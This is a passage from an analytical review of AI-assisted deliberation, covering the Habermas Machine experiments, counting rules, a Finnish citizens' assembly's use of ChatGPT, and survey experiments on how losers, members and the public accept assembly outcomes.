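If the scores are equal, the probability is 50%. If i scores one point more, it is 73%.

Tessler and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see which ones mattered. They report in their 2026 paper that the simulated election in steps 3 and 4 contributed most to members' endorsement of the statements. Much of the system's success therefore came from choosing well among drafts.

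### How the counting rule changes the result

The Habermas Machine counts votes by the Schulze method, which compares statements two at a time. A statement that beats each of the others wins. Suppose five people are considering a drug consumption room. Statement A supports opening it, B supports a one-year trial as a compromise, and C opposes it.

| | Three members | Two members |
|---|---|---|
| First choice | A | C |
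| Second choice | B | B |
| Third choice | C | A |

A beats both B and C by 3–2, so it wins even though two members rank it last. A rule that protected the worst-off member would instead choose the statement whose lowest ranking was highest. B would win because it is the only statement that nobody ranks last.

Rankings also ignore how strongly people feel. Suppose the three supporters rate A at 7 out of 10, B at 6 and C at 1, while the two opponents rate C at 7, B at 6 and A at 1. B has the highest total, with 30 points against 23 for A and 17 for C. But adding up ratings encourages people to exaggerate. If the three supporters rated B at 0, its total would fall to 12 and A would win. Tessler and colleagues mention this danger, and also doubt that the same rating means the same thing to different people.

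*Towards Automating Deliberation?* (Palomo Hernández, 2025) criticises the system's idea of fairness as utilitarian because it aims for the highest average agreement. This criticism fits a 2022 predecessor, which added up predicted ratings, better than the version that uses the Schulze method. The paper's broader point still holds, since any counting rule favours some members over others.

Sometimes no statement beats all the others. Suppose that in a group of nine, four people rank the statements A, B, C, three rank them B, C, A and two rank them C, A, B. A beats B by 6–3, B beats C by 7–2 and C beats A by 5–4. In such cases, the Schulze method also counts indirect wins, and measures each chain of wins by its smallest majority. A beats C through B with at least six votes at each step, which is more than C's five direct votes against A. B beats A through C with only five votes at the weakest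 step, which is fewer than A's six direct votes against B, so A wins.

Pairwise comparison also keeps near-duplicate statements from splitting the vote. If three members of a group of five support the room and the model writes three versions of A, each supporter might have a different favourite. C would then win a simple count of first choices with two votes. In pairwise comparisons, each version of A would still beat C by 3–2.

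No counting rule can choose a statement that the model hasn't written. Suppose two of the five members rank statements A, B and C in the order A, B, C, two rank them C, B, A and one ranks them B, A, C. B beats both A and C 3–2. If the model never writes B, A beats C 3–2, although nobody's preferences have changed.

A wrong prediction can have the same effect. If the system predicts that the fifth member will rank the statements A, B, C, but that person prefers B, the simulated election looks like the first example and A wins. Members later cast their own votes, but only on the statements they are shown.

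The counting rule and the model that generates the candidates are therefore both political choices. Tessler and colleagues largely accept this. They note that organisers could change the counting rule to give minorities more weight, and that the original system did nothing to ensure varied candidates beyond excluding exact duplicates. They would like the set of candidates to reflect the balance of opinion in the group. They also warn that predictions may be less accurate for people who write non-standard English or find it hard to explain their views, and suggest that the system could ask them to clarify.

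### Who the human mediators were

To compare the Habermas Machine with people, Tessler and colleagues recruited 75 groups of six and randomly chose one member of each to mediate. These mediators were ordinary participants from an online recruitment platform who received some training and a bonus each time the group preferred their statement. For each question, the other members saw one statement by the mediator and one by the machine, and they preferred the machine's 56% of the time.

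The machine's statements averaged 126 words against 105, and people tended to favour longer statements, but members still endorsed the machine's more strongly after the researchers allowed for length. A separate panel of 155 people found the machine's statements clearer, more informative and less likely to reflect the writer's own opinion. The panel saw no clear difference in whether the statements summarised the opinions fairly or included the minority view.

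This is a modest win over amateur mediators. A professional facilitator might have done better, and the mediators had no chance to revise their drafts after hearing objections, which is a large part of a facilitator's job. Each mediator submitted one statement, while the machine selected from 16. Because that selection contributed so much to the machine's success, a person who wrote several drafts and used the same selection software might have matched it. The machine had a clearer advantage in speed, taking seconds while the mediators took several minutes.

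The political philosophers Joshua Cohen and Henrik Kugelberg raised a different concern in a letter to *Science* in May 2025. According to MINT Lab's *Letter in Science (2025)*, they argued that people may have trusted the system because they assumed it was objective and misunderstood design choices such as the ranking method. In the worked examples, a member might accept A as the group's common ground without knowing that another reasonable rule would have picked B.

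This explanation is possible because the participants knew that an algorithm had written the group statements, but the experiments didn't test it. Researchers could do so by showing people the same statement and telling half of them that a person wrote it. Henrik Skaug Sætra, who studies the ethics of technology, calls for this kind of research in "Computation and Deliberation," published in *Communications of the ACM*.

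Tessler and colleagues propose explaining the system to members and letting them see and correct its predictions about them. That would clear up some misunderstandings, including a wrong prediction about the fifth member in the example. Members would also need to know which statement would have won under other counting rules, and software could easily show them.

### Did the groups become less divided?

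The main experiments involved 1,692 people in 349 groups. To measure division, Tessler and colleagues asked members before and after whether they agreed with a position, such as "taxes are too high", and took the difference between the percentage who agreed and the percentage who disagreed. A group of five that splits 3–2 scores 20, a 4–1 split scores 60 and unanimity scores 100.

The average score rose by about 8 points, roughly what would happen if one dissenter joined the majority in every fifth discussion. In one set of groups, the share of discussions with everyone on the same side increased from 23% to 39%. The measure only records which side people are on, so it misses members who move closer together without changing sides.

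Another 372 people read and rated each other's opinions, with no mediator and no group statement. Their scores didn't change, so seeing other people's arguments isn't enough to explain the fall in division. But they also wrote no critiques, so the comparison can't show whether the statement or the critique made the difference.

The mediator may not need to be an AI. In an exploratory analysis, the researchers found similar convergence in the rounds where the group preferred the human mediator's statement. They suggest that the method of mediation may matter more than whether a human or an AI does it. If so, a capable human mediator could provide this benefit to a small group, and organisers would need AI mainly for speed or scale.

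Members reported no change in their views in 60% of cases and a move towards the group's opinion in 30%. Yet in two-thirds of cases they chose the final group statement over their own original text as the best expression of their current view. Some may have found that the machine's wording expressed their opinion better than their own, while others may have endorsed a text that was broad enough to include their opinion.

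### Critiques and the minority

Members preferred the revised statement to the first version about two-thirds of the time. People may like a text better after putting more work into it, so the researchers ran another experiment with 245 people. Everyone wrote critiques, but some of the revised statements came from a version of the system that never received them. Members still preferred the statements that took their critiques into account.

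The critiques also gave minorities more influence. To measure this, the researchers converted each text into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, then placed it on a line between a clear "yes" and a clear "no" to the question. They modelled the position of a group statement, s, as a weighted average of the minority's position, m, and the majority's, M:

s = w·m + (1 − w)·M

On average, 29% of a group's members were in the minority. The minority's weight, w, was 0.29 in the first statements, matching its share of the group, and 0.36 in the revised ones. On a scale where the majority's position is 1 and the minority's is 0, the statement moved from 0.71 to 0.64. The minority's greater weight is encouraging because ordinary AI summaries often under-represent unusual views. It also suggests that letting people object to a draft protects those views better than trying to get the first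 version right.

But the measure is crude. Positions on the line accounted for only about 41% of the variation in members' ratings of how much they agreed. A statement could also move towards the minority by sounding less certain, without including the minority's best reason. If one person objects that the drug consumption room would be next door to a recovery hostel, a revised statement that acknowledges "concerns about location" might score well without mentioning the hostel.

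Although minorities had greater weight in the text, opinions moved towards the majority overall. The side that began as the majority gained members in 29 to 32% of discussions, and the minority did in 20 to 26%.

### A representative sample

The researchers repeated the procedure with 200 people who resembled the UK population in age, gender, ethnicity, socioeconomic status and region. The Sortition Foundation, which organises lotteries for assemblies, recruited the participants, who discussed nine questions over three weekly one-hour sessions. They endorsed the statements about as strongly as before, and division fell again.

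Tessler and colleagues call this a virtual citizens' assembly, but it had no expert witnesses or learning period, and its members never met. It therefore shows that the drafting method works with a more representative group, but provides little evidence of how the method would perform after members had spent six weekends hearing evidence.

Because every group discussed the same questions, the researchers could check whether they all moved in the same direction. They found signs of this on five of the nine questions, though the evidence was weaker for the last three in this table:

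| Position | Support before | Support after |
|---|---|---|
| Reduce the number of people in prison | 60% | 75% |
| Make it easier for asylum seekers to enter the UK | 39% | 51% |
| Encourage national pride | 42% | 57% |
| Raise the minimum wage | 77% | 85% |
| Reach net zero emissions | 75% | 80% |

Views on Brexit didn't change. Opposition to free childcare from birth rose from 33% to 41%, but that could be due to chance.

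Groups may have shifted in the same direction because good arguments arose in many of them, or because the model steered them. The researchers checked whether groups that received more statements leaning towards "agree" also moved further towards agreement. They found no statistically significant link and concluded that bias in the model was not the cause. But this test compares groups with one another, so it could miss a bias that pushed every group the same way. A simple left-wing bias is unlikely to explain the shifts, since support for national pride increased along with support for admitting asylum seekers. A better test would give some groups a different model or a human mediator on the same questions.

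### Endorsement without an exchange of reasons

The Carnegie Endowment (2026) explains that many theorists of deliberative democracy hold that a decision's legitimacy comes from the quality of the reasoning behind it, and that adding up preferences isn't enough. By that standard, a well-liked statement could still come from a poor process. Palomo Hernández points out that members take part in each discussion only four times, twice to write and twice to evaluate. They never have to defend their opinions to anyone who disagrees, and he argues that the system treats their preferences as something to satisfy when deliberation should help form them.

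Sætra makes a similar objection, comparing the participants to people isolated in pods. He thinks friction helps people understand each other's values, and criticises the researchers for not measuring whether participants came to respect or trust one another.

Some reasoning did reach other members, because people explained their opinions and the machine used those explanations in its statements. In surveys, members mostly felt they had influenced the result and almost never reported unwanted pressure to adopt a view. Tessler and colleagues accept that people lose some chances to build trust and empathy when they don't meet, but consider it an open question whether a good proposal, or its long-term acceptance, depends on trust and empathy.

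That reply is reasonable if the aim is only to produce a text. It is less convincing for an assembly. A member may need to ask what someone meant or explain why a compromise is unacceptable, but the machine passes on only what it predicts will help people agree.

Critics also dispute whether agreement is the right goal. The system is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, but Palomo Hernández argues that its designers misread him. In his account, Habermas thinks people must be open to agreement to argue honestly, but doesn't expect them to reach it. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) attributes much the same criticism to Volpe. Palomo Hernández adds that the system must always produce a statement and can't conclude that the members' positions are irreconcilable.

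Tessler and colleagues answer that common ground can include a clear account of disagreement, in the form "the group agrees on X, but disagrees on Y". They intend such statements as proposals for members to discuss, revise or reject. The machine can write such a statement, but it will select one only if it predicts that members will rank it highly. If they prefer a vaguer text that makes them sound united, it will select that text instead. An organiser who wants an honest record of disagreement would have to ask for one explicitly, or always publish one alongside the group statement.

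The system would face harder conditions in real politics. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* includes the objection that deliberative approaches tend to overlook how organised groups compete for power. Members with a stake in the result might misstate their opinions to influence the draft. Tessler and colleagues acknowledge that the system relies on people being sincere, and call for research on how it could be manipulated.

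### From five people to a thousand

The experiments used groups of up to five, but the main attraction of AI is that it can work with far more people. Tessler and colleagues warn that seeking maximum endorsement in a large group might produce short, bland statements. Almost everyone could endorse "We want fewer drug deaths and a safe neighbourhood", but it would not help a council decide whether to open the room. With 1,000 opinions, it would also be hard to notice if the machine had invented some.

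One proposal is to draft in stages. A thousand residents would form 100 virtual tables of ten, and the AI would draft a statement for each table. It would then combine these statements in groups of ten, and combine the ten results into a final statement, making 111 statements in all. Residents could check whether their own table's statement was fair and see what happened to it at each later stage.

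However, drafting in stages can distort opinion, much as electoral districts can. Suppose each table passes on only its majority's view. If 400 of the 1,000 residents oppose the room and are spread evenly, they lose 6–4 at every table and their view disappears at the first stage. Conversely, a minority of only 216 could win if it had six people at each of six tables in each of six clusters. The Habermas Machine's statements give minorities some weight, so the distortion should be smaller in practice. But Tessler and colleagues present the method as an idea for testing, and organisers would have to check that minority views survive each stage.

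One way to preserve minority views is to publish several statements. *Habermolt* (2026) describes work on "generative social choice", in which Fish and colleagues combine language models with voting theory to choose a set of statements that represents people's opinions proportionally. If 40 of 100 people opposed a drug consumption room, for example, about two of five statements would express their views. This avoids forcing opponents into a bland compromise. But it doesn't produce a decision, so an assembly would still have to debate the statements and vote.

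### Members write, AI sorts

A Finnish assembly on household energy use left more of the writing to its members. The two ministries responsible for energy and climate policy wanted to hear citizens' views, and researchers organised the assembly in January and February 2025. Jäske, Kulha and colleagues explain in *Supporting Citizens' Assemblies with AI Tools* that joint statements help mini-publics influence policy but are often cumbersome to write. They wanted to see where AI could speed up the work.

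*Tekoäly puntaroivan kansalaiskeskustelun tukena* (Jäske, Leino and colleagues, 2025) presents the organisers' results. They sent 8,000 random invitations and recruited just over 50 people, who met for two days online and four in Helsinki. Members heard experts and talked in small groups with trained human moderators. The organisers used ChatGPT 4o, a general-purpose chatbot, several times during or between meetings.

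They first used it to condense members' questions to experts. On the first day, it turned questions from all the groups into a list of nine. On the second day, members wrote and chose their own. On the third, it condensed all the groups' questions on energy poverty. For a session on energy advice, each moderator used it to reduce a group's questions to two, which members could put in order but not edit. Members rated the day's questions from 0 to 10:

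| | Day 1, AI | Day 2, members | Day 3, AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful | 7.9 | 5.6 | 4.4 |
| Understandable | 8.2 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Varied | 7.0 | 7.7 | 5.9 |

Members rated the first day's AI questions as more useful than their own, so these scores don't show that members always write better questions. The first day covered the energy system in general, which suited broad questions. By the third day, members knew more and wanted specific answers, and they complained that the AI questions were too general and too "nice". The moderators' rating for variety fell from 7.9 on the first day to 2.6 on the third.

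The organisers also noticed that critical questions had disappeared. ChatGPT dropped one member's question about whether Finland had to belong to the electricity exchange and what would happen if it left, along with other "why" questions. For the energy advice session, it produced the same questions for nearly every group, so the experts gave rather one-sided information. The day before, experts had answered the members' own questions and told the organisers that these had put them on the spot.

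The question about the exchange may have been lost partly because of the instructions. They specified the questions that best described the members' information needs, with no request to keep challenging or unusual ones. Different instructions might have kept it in, but letting members edit the list would have been more reliable.

ChatGPT did better with the statement itself. Members had proposed 27 facts that every Finn should know about the energy system, and ChatGPT grouped and condensed them into at most ten. Members rated these drafts 7.3 out of 10 for truthfulness but only 4.7 for being finished. They then checked and rewrote them, and voted to keep eight. Editing took longer than the organisers had allowed. A later fact-check led to only one correction.

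ChatGPT had a smaller role in the recommendations. Members had written more than 120, and ChatGPT sorted similar ones under headings. The members spent a weekend merging and rewriting them, then voted on each and kept 22. Moderators thought the sorting had made it easier to combine proposals and remove duplicates, though one worried that interesting details had been lost.

The assembly approved the whole statement unanimously by a show of hands. Yet members rated the usefulness of the final recommendations at an average of only 6.4 out of 10, and individual ratings varied widely. As at the French convention on the end of life, some members evidently approved a text without being convinced by all of it.

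The published statement also slightly overstates the members' role. It describes the facts and recommendations as entirely their work, and mentions AI only for condensing questions and grouping the facts and recommendations. But ChatGPT had also condensed the facts before members rewrote them. Officials who receive a statement may still care who wrote the first version.

Members ended the assembly mildly positive about AI, rating its usefulness at 6.7 out of 10, almost the same as after the first day. Jäske and colleagues recommend returning AI output to the people who supplied the material, giving them enough time to restore what was lost, and letting them decide the final content. One moderator wondered whether people would write less carefully if they thought of their text as raw material for a machine, although no member had said so.

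The pilot had no similar assembly without AI to compare against, so it can't show how much time ChatGPT saved or whether the final text was better. *How AI Affects Deliberative Processes and Their Outcomes?*, by Jäske, Kulha and colleagues, introduces the team's later randomised experiment, which makes that kind of comparison.

The Finnish method and the Habermas Machine could also work together. A moderator in Finland suggested running the same instruction several times and having a person choose the most varied result. Tessler and colleagues suggest that a human facilitator could use their system to prepare drafts, then edit them before showing the group. In an assembly, the members themselves could choose among several drafts after they have talked, then rewrite the one they prefer.

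## Whether members, losers and the wider public accept the result

An assembly can approve a statement unanimously while most of the people affected have never heard of it. A council that opens a drug consumption room because an assembly recommended one still has to deal with the assembly members who voted no, the residents next door and the wider public.

### Members can rate the day highly and still feel they lost

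Members usually rate their assembly highly, as they did in Ireland and Finland. *Have a little faith in deliberation?* (Jacobs, 2024), a study of a 2022 assembly on climate policy in the Dutch province of Gelderland, suggests that such ratings can miss something important. The organisers sent 30,000 random invitations, and 152 people came to the first of four full-day meetings. Jacobs surveyed members on the morning and evening of the second day, when they first deliberated in small groups, and analysed 105 members' answers.

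Jacobs measured populist attitudes, the belief that politics is a struggle between good ordinary people and a corrupt elite. These attitudes matter for losers' consent because people who hold them strongly are less willing to concede victory to the party with the most votes, according to a meta-analysis that Jacobs cites. Members rated six statements from 1 to 5, and Jacobs classed the 35% who averaged at least 3.5 in the morning as populist. By the evening, their scores had fallen by about 0.14 points relative to everyone else's.

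Part of that fall may be chance variation, because some people will have ticked slightly higher numbers than usual in the morning and would tend to give lower ones in the evening whatever happened in between. Jacobs considered this and found that the three highest scorers' numbers had not dropped, but three people are too few to settle the question for a third of the participants.

Climate sceptics moved the other way and became more populist. The assembly assumed that human activity is changing the climate, so its recommendations were likely to go against them whatever the details. Yet they didn't rate the group discussions or the organisation significantly worse than other members did, so an organiser who read only the evaluation forms would have thought the day went well.

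The study covers one day and has no comparison group, so it can't show whether the change lasted. *Small-Scale Deliberation and Mass Democracy* (van der Does and Jacquet, 2021) reviewed 60 studies published between 1999 and 2018 and found only tentative evidence for most of the long-term effects on members and effects on people who hadn't taken part. Later experiments have produced more evidence about the public than about members.

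### Does an assembly help the public accept a decision?

*Scaling Up?* (Germann, Marien and Muradova, 2022) reports a survey experiment with 1,309 people in Ireland, where about two-thirds of voters had heard of the national assembly. Respondents read about a proposal to pay every adult a basic income of €200 a week and said whether they supported it. They then read an invented account of how Ireland had decided the matter, in which their side always lost.

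The researchers varied two things at random. Either parliament or a referendum made the final decision. Before that, an assembly had recommended what the respondent wanted, had recommended the opposite, or had played no part. Respondents rated the fairness of the process and their willingness to accept the decision, both from 0 to 10. The regression coefficients imply these averages:

| | Fairness, parliament decides | Fairness, referendum decides | Acceptance, parliament decides | Acceptance, referendum decides |
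|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assembly | 4.7 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 6.8 |
| Assembly sided with the respondent, but the decision ignored it | 5.0 | 6.9 | 5.6 | 7.0 |
| Assembly sided against the respondent, and the decision followed it | 5.9 | 6.9 | 6.3 | 7.1 |

When parliament followed an assembly, losers rated the process 1.2 points fairer and were 0.8 points more willing to accept the decision than when there was no assembly. They did so even though they had just learned that a randomly chosen group of citizens also disagreed with them. Persuasion does not seem to explain the difference, since respondents changed their minds about the basic income equally often in every version of the story.

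A referendum had a larger effect than an assembly, raising perceived fairness by 1.6 points and acceptance by 1.3 even when no assembly was held. Germann and colleagues suggest that people may find a procedure fairer when everyone has a say than when only a small group chosen by lot does. They ask whether assemblies are good value if the aim is acceptance, but note that an assembly may also improve public debate.

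The gains from an assembly came from people who rated their trust in politicians at 5 or lower out of 10. People with more trust responded about the same with or without an assembly. This is encouraging for sponsors, who most need to reach distrustful citizens.

Less encouragingly, 22% of respondents couldn't recall, minutes after reading the story, whether it had involved an assembly. The results were similar among those who remembered everything correctly. But people who glance at a headline will take in less than survey respondents, so the effect outside an experiment is probably smaller.

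Germann and colleagues left winners out of their experiment because earlier research had found that people who get the result they want tend to accept it however it came about. They consider having more winners the surest way to raise acceptance. Because they didn't study winners, they can't say how much of the gap in acceptance between winners and losers an assembly closes.

### When the government ignores the assembly

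In Ireland, overruling an assembly removed most of its benefit, but an experiment in Flanders, the Dutch-speaking region of Belgium, found that it did harm. For *Can the use of minipublics backfire?* (2022), Van Dijk and Lefevere had 3,102 people read mock newspaper articles about how the Flemish government would spend an extra €10 million on transport. Some read that the government had made the decision internally. Others read that it had first convened 50 randomly selected citizens, who recommended two measures, and that it then adopted both, one or neither.

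The table compares the assembly versions with the one in which the government decided internally. All the scales have seven points.

| | Government adopts both | Government adopts neither |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness of the process | +0.64 | −0.64 |
| Willingness to accept the decision | +0.45 | −0.53 |
| Trust in the government on transport | +0.20 | −0.26 |
| Trust in the government generally | no clear change | −0.24 |

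On these figures, a government that follows half its assemblies and ignores the other half would gain nothing in perceived fairness and lose a little acceptance and trust. When the government adopted one of two recommendations, which is closer to what most sponsors do, scores were still 0.15 to 0.32 points lower than without an assembly. Van Dijk and Lefevere treat this result as exploratory.

Respondents had ranked eight transport measures beforehand, so the researchers could check whether people were merely reacting to getting what they wanted. The effects on perceived fairness held however much respondents liked the measures the government chose. The effect on acceptance was less consistent. Among people who got measures they strongly disliked, an assembly whose advice the government followed didn't significantly increase willingness to accept them. This casts doubt on the hope that assemblies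 secure losers' consent, although it may only reflect how few people were in that group.

Ignoring the assembly reduced acceptance in Flanders but not in Ireland. The fact that all the Irish respondents disliked the outcome doesn't explain the difference. In Flanders, the harm to acceptance seemed to be greatest among such people, so the Irish experiment should have found more of it.

The comparison groups may explain the difference. Every Irish respondent first read that the matter could go to an assembly, and a third of them then learned that it hadn't. Some of that third may have felt that the government had denied citizens a say, which would lower their scores and make even an ignored assembly score well by comparison. The Flemish comparison group never read about an assembly. If this explanation is right, the Flemish result is the better guide to how people react when a government ignores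 an assembly they hadn't expected, and the Irish result is the better guide where people have come to expect assemblies. Nobody has tested this explanation. The Flemish sample also came from a volunteer panel that overrepresented older, educated and politically interested men, who may pay more attention to whether a government keeps its word.

Neither experiment found much benefit from an assembly whose recommendations the sponsor ignores. If AI makes assemblies cheaper and governments therefore commission five times as many, but act on no more recommendations than before, the public will hear about many more broken promises.

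### People like me, with limited powers

Almost nobody who hears about an assembly was in it, so support from outsiders must depend on something other than having had a say, possibly on resemblance to the members. Van Dijk, Pow and Marien report in *How minipublics can help democracy* that outsiders who see the members as "people like them" are more supportive of the assembly and its outcomes. In a survey experiment described in *The right kind of participation?*, Jacobs and Kaufmann found that people considered a process with an assembly more legitimate than one with no participation, but no more legitimate than one that anybody could choose to join. This suggests that selecting members by lottery is not what wins people over.

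If resemblance matters, so does who appears to have written the recommendations. Citizens may defer to a nurse and a bus driver who spent six weekends on a question, but they have less reason to defer to a text they believe a model produced, even if the nurse and the bus driver edited every line. A report's description of how AI was used, such as the Finnish statement's account of what ChatGPT did, could therefore affect the public more than the members, who had seen the editing for themselves.

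*Empowered Minipublics for Democratic Renewal* reports identical experiments in the United States, Ireland and Finland in which people judged made-up assemblies with varying features. Respondents in all three countries found assemblies moderately attractive but were very reluctant to give them power and autonomy. They also wanted safeguards, such as a large membership or a large majority behind each recommendation. Support for powerful assemblies was higher among people who had taken part in an assembly and among those who trusted other citizens but not politicians.

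This finding and the Flemish results leave sponsors in a difficult position, because the public doesn't want assemblies to make the decisions but resents a government that asks for an assembly's advice and then rejects it. Requiring the government to give reasons for its response to each recommendation might address both concerns, but neither the Irish nor the Flemish experiment varied whether the government explained itself.

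AI could help to meet the wish for larger assemblies, but only if people are willing to have models facilitate and summarise their discussions.

### The AI penalty

Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Deliberation*, tested that willingness in a February 2025 survey of 1,850 people in Germany who matched the adult population on age, gender, region and education. Each respondent read descriptions of six tasks involved in running a deliberation, picked at random from a set of 12 that ranged from choosing participants to summarising contributions and checking facts. Three of the six descriptions said that "AI tools" did the work and three said that human moderators did, but the wording was otherwise almost identical.

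After each description, respondents rated their interest in taking part from 1 to 7. They also rated five statements about the quality of the process: whether people like them would be heard, whether it would find the best policy, whether it was fair, whether they trusted it and whether it made room for diverse views.

Interest was 0.30 points lower when AI did the task, and expected quality was 0.29 points lower. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch call this an "AI penalty". It is clearly not due to chance, but it is modest. The penalty is about 0.15 standard deviations for interest, which averaged 3.95 and varied widely between people, and about 0.22 for expected quality, which varied less.

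People objected most to AI summarising members' contributions, highlighting arguments, mapping where people agree and adding up opinions, which are the tasks for which researchers consider AI most promising. Respondents saw little difference between AI and humans for fact-checking, which Jungherr and Rauchfleisch thought AI was less suited to at the time. One reading is that people object to AI deciding what their own words mean, but not to it checking an expert's figures.

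The average hides large differences between people. Respondents also rated AI's risks to society, such as unemployment and loss of control, on a scale from 1 to 7 with an average of 4.58. For a person with a risk score of r and average views on everything else, the model predicts this difference in interest between AI and human facilitation:

difference = −0.30 − 0.13 × (r − 4.58)

Someone two points less worried than average would be almost indifferent (−0.04), while someone two points more worried would be put off nearly twice as much as the average person (−0.56). People who expected great benefits from AI, or who thought it could develop humour, morals or consciousness, were also less put off. General views about technology in daily life made no difference.

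Jungherr and Rauchfleisch describe this as a new deliberative divide. Organisers already struggle to recruit people with little interest in politics. If an assembly uses AI, they may also lose people who distrust AI, and they wouldn't be able to tell from the usual lottery. Suppose half the population is wary of AI, and 4% of them accept an invitation compared with 6% of everyone else. Wary people would then make up only 40% of the volunteers. A second draw that balances age, sex, education and region could still leave an assembly of 100 with about ten too few wary members, which would matter a great deal if the assembly were discussing AI.

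Organisers could ask volunteers how they feel about AI and correct for their answers in the second draw. The correction would be incomplete, because wary people who volunteer are likely to be less wary than those who decline. Offering a table with a human facilitator and no recording might persuade some of those who would otherwise decline.

The experiment may overstate the penalty. Each respondent saw both AI and human versions, so many will have noticed what the researchers were comparing and answered accordingly. The descriptions also offered only AI or humans, not a combination of the two. In Esch-sur-Alzette a facilitator checked the AI summaries, and in Finland the members rewrote the AI drafts. The German survey didn't measure how people would react to an honest description of either arrangement.

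### Does a reaction to a description predict a reaction to the real thing?

People who have used these systems often like them. Members of groups that used the Habermas Machine preferred its statements to those of amateur mediators, and participants in the charity experiment tended to prefer the rounds with an AI facilitator. Jungherr and Rauchfleisch acknowledge the contrast and suggest that people may view the systems more favourably after using them.

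Using an AI system may make people more accepting of it, but these results don't show that. Everyone who rated a system after using it had already agreed to take part in a study. The ratings leave out people who would have refused, so even if users gave high scores, everyone else may be much less accepting of AI. Experience also doesn't always help. The Finnish experiment randomly assigned people who had agreed to take part to a human or an automated moderator, and those with the automated one were less satisfied. That moderator was a simple program, not a language model.

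People invited to an assembly have to decide whether to join before experiencing it, and the wider public will never experience it and will judge it on a sentence or two in the news. A survey built on short descriptions is therefore fairly realistic for both groups, as Jungherr and Rauchfleisch argue, but it is a poor guide to what members will think by their third weekend.

The penalty could also change over time. The respondents in February 2025 had little experience of AI, rating how often they used it at an average of 2.72 on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (very often). Jungherr and Rauchfleisch expect that attitudes could worsen if people lose their jobs to AI, improve if they see benefits, or stop mattering once AI is ordinary. They also warn that the penalty may differ between countries.

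An assembly could measure the penalty in real behaviour by mentioning AI in a randomly chosen half of its invitations. In Gelderland, 11% of the 30,000 people invited accepted. In a mailing of that size, a drop from 11% to 10% would mean 150 fewer volunteers in the AI half, too many to put down to chance. The organisers could also compare the two groups of volunteers to learn who had stayed away.

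### Hearing the people who outvoted you

In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) tried to use AI to strengthen losers' consent directly. They thought people might accept a defeat more easily if they had heard the winners explain, in their own voices, what had led them to their views.

The team recruited 181 people in the United States through an online platform. About half first did a 45-minute spoken interview with an AI, which asked about their lives and their views on the minimum wage, race and gender in hiring, and whether companies should hire domestically first. A language model then read each transcript, predicted how much that person would support a given proposal, and picked out relevant personal experiences.

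A week later, everyone voted on three proposals, including a federal minimum wage of $30 an hour. Half the participants, chosen separately from the interview, then explored a chart that showed each interviewee as a figure positioned by predicted support. They had to open three profiles from across the range, each with a short biography and recorded extracts from the interview. Everyone then saw a page showing whether the proposal had passed.

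| | Saw the chart | Did not see the chart |
|---|---|---|
| AI interview | 42 people | 48 people |
| No interview | 44 people | 47 people |

Fulay and colleagues designed the study so that the announced result always went against the participant, because people examine a process most closely when they lose.

Among people who hadn't done the interview, the chart raised trust in the process by 0.71 standard deviations and understanding of how the decision came about by 0.77. If trust follows a bell curve, the average person who saw the chart trusted the process more than did about three-quarters of those who hadn't seen it. The sample was small, so the true effect on trust could plausibly be anywhere from 0.41 to 1.01. Participants who saw the chart also viewed others as more rational and more worthy of respect. The gain in willingness to abide by the decision was smaller, at 0.34, and less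 certain.

Participants' views on the policies hardly changed. Someone who wanted a higher minimum wage still wanted it after hearing from people who didn't. The chart seems to have made defeat more acceptable to the losers without changing their minds, which is close to what losers' consent means. But people who saw the chart were more likely to report that their views had shifted, even though their answers before and after showed no meaningful change.

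The AI interview made people feel more heard, by 0.51 standard deviations, even though half of the interviewees never saw their words used. But it didn't make them more willing to accept losing. Among people who had done the interview, the chart raised trust by only 0.18 standard deviations (0.71 minus an interaction of 0.53). Fulay and colleagues suggest that people who had put more into the process reacted more strongly when it went against them. One interviewee said that if the vote went the way they wanted, "they must have listened", and that a defeat would mean they hadn't.

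Another possible explanation is that the model misplaced some interviewees, who could see their own positions on the chart. It put people on the right side of an issue 82% of the time. Those who saw that it was wrong about them may have doubted what it told them about others, and had reason to. The study can't separate this explanation from disappointment. Disappointment would be hard to prevent through better design, but a better model or a real vote could fix the misplacements.

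The size of the benefit also depends on what the researchers compared it with. Participants without the chart saw only a result and a line of justification, and some called the process a black box. Almost any account of who had voted and why might have raised their trust, so a plain page of vote totals and written reasons would have been a tougher comparison. The experiment can't show whether the voices, the chart or simply having more to look at made the difference. Participants also lost nothing real, because no minimum wage was going to change, while an assembly member who has argued for legal cannabis over six weekends and loses by one vote has much more to accept.

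### Trust in a misleading chart

To make every participant lose, the researchers prepared sets of profiles in advance whose average predicted support would make the chart agree with the announced result. Supporters of the $30 minimum wage saw a crowd that mostly opposed it and were told it had failed, while opponents saw a crowd that mostly favoured it and were told it had passed.

All the recordings were genuine, but the choice of which ones to show each viewer could still mislead. Suppose 90 people had given interviews, 45 on each side. The software could show a supporter interviews with 30 opponents and 15 supporters, and show an opponent 30 supporters and 15 opponents. Nobody's words would be altered and every biography would be accurate, but the two viewers would form opposite beliefs about what the group wanted. Both would be wrong, because the group was evenly split.

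Trust rose anyway. One participant suspected the percentages weren't real, then decided the profiles must be genuine after "hearing myself" among them. The profiles were genuine, but that didn't show whether the percentages were. Another liked being able to "see how people voted", although the chart showed a model's predictions for a selected set of people and the result was fixed in advance.

The researchers had a good reason for this design, which gave supporters and opponents of each proposal a comparable experience of losing. It also showed that software can make a decision seem legitimate with a display that misreports the group's views. Nobody saw an accurate display, so it is unknown whether one would do better. Researchers could test this by showing some losers the true distribution and others a skewed one. If trust rose equally in both groups, trust scores would be useless for detecting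 this kind of distortion. A larger rise among those shown the true distribution would suggest that people respond to the difference, and the scores could then help reveal distortion.

Until somebody runs that test, a high satisfaction or trust score is weak evidence that a process was fair. For example, climate sceptics in Gelderland left more populist but did not give the discussions lower ratings, and participants in the charity experiment preferred AI facilitators that may have influenced where their money went. Low scores are more useful because they can alert organisers to a problem they can investigate, as when people in the Finnish automated groups reported feeling less heard.

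A defender of the chart could fairly reply that people need to see how a decision was made, and that hiding the process doesn't protect them from manipulation. The interviews support this. Participants who saw only the result asked for vote totals, the other side's reasons and some way to question the outcome. Some suspected rigging and were right that somebody had set the result, but they could not prove it. Removing the chart would have left participants less informed without making them any less deceived.

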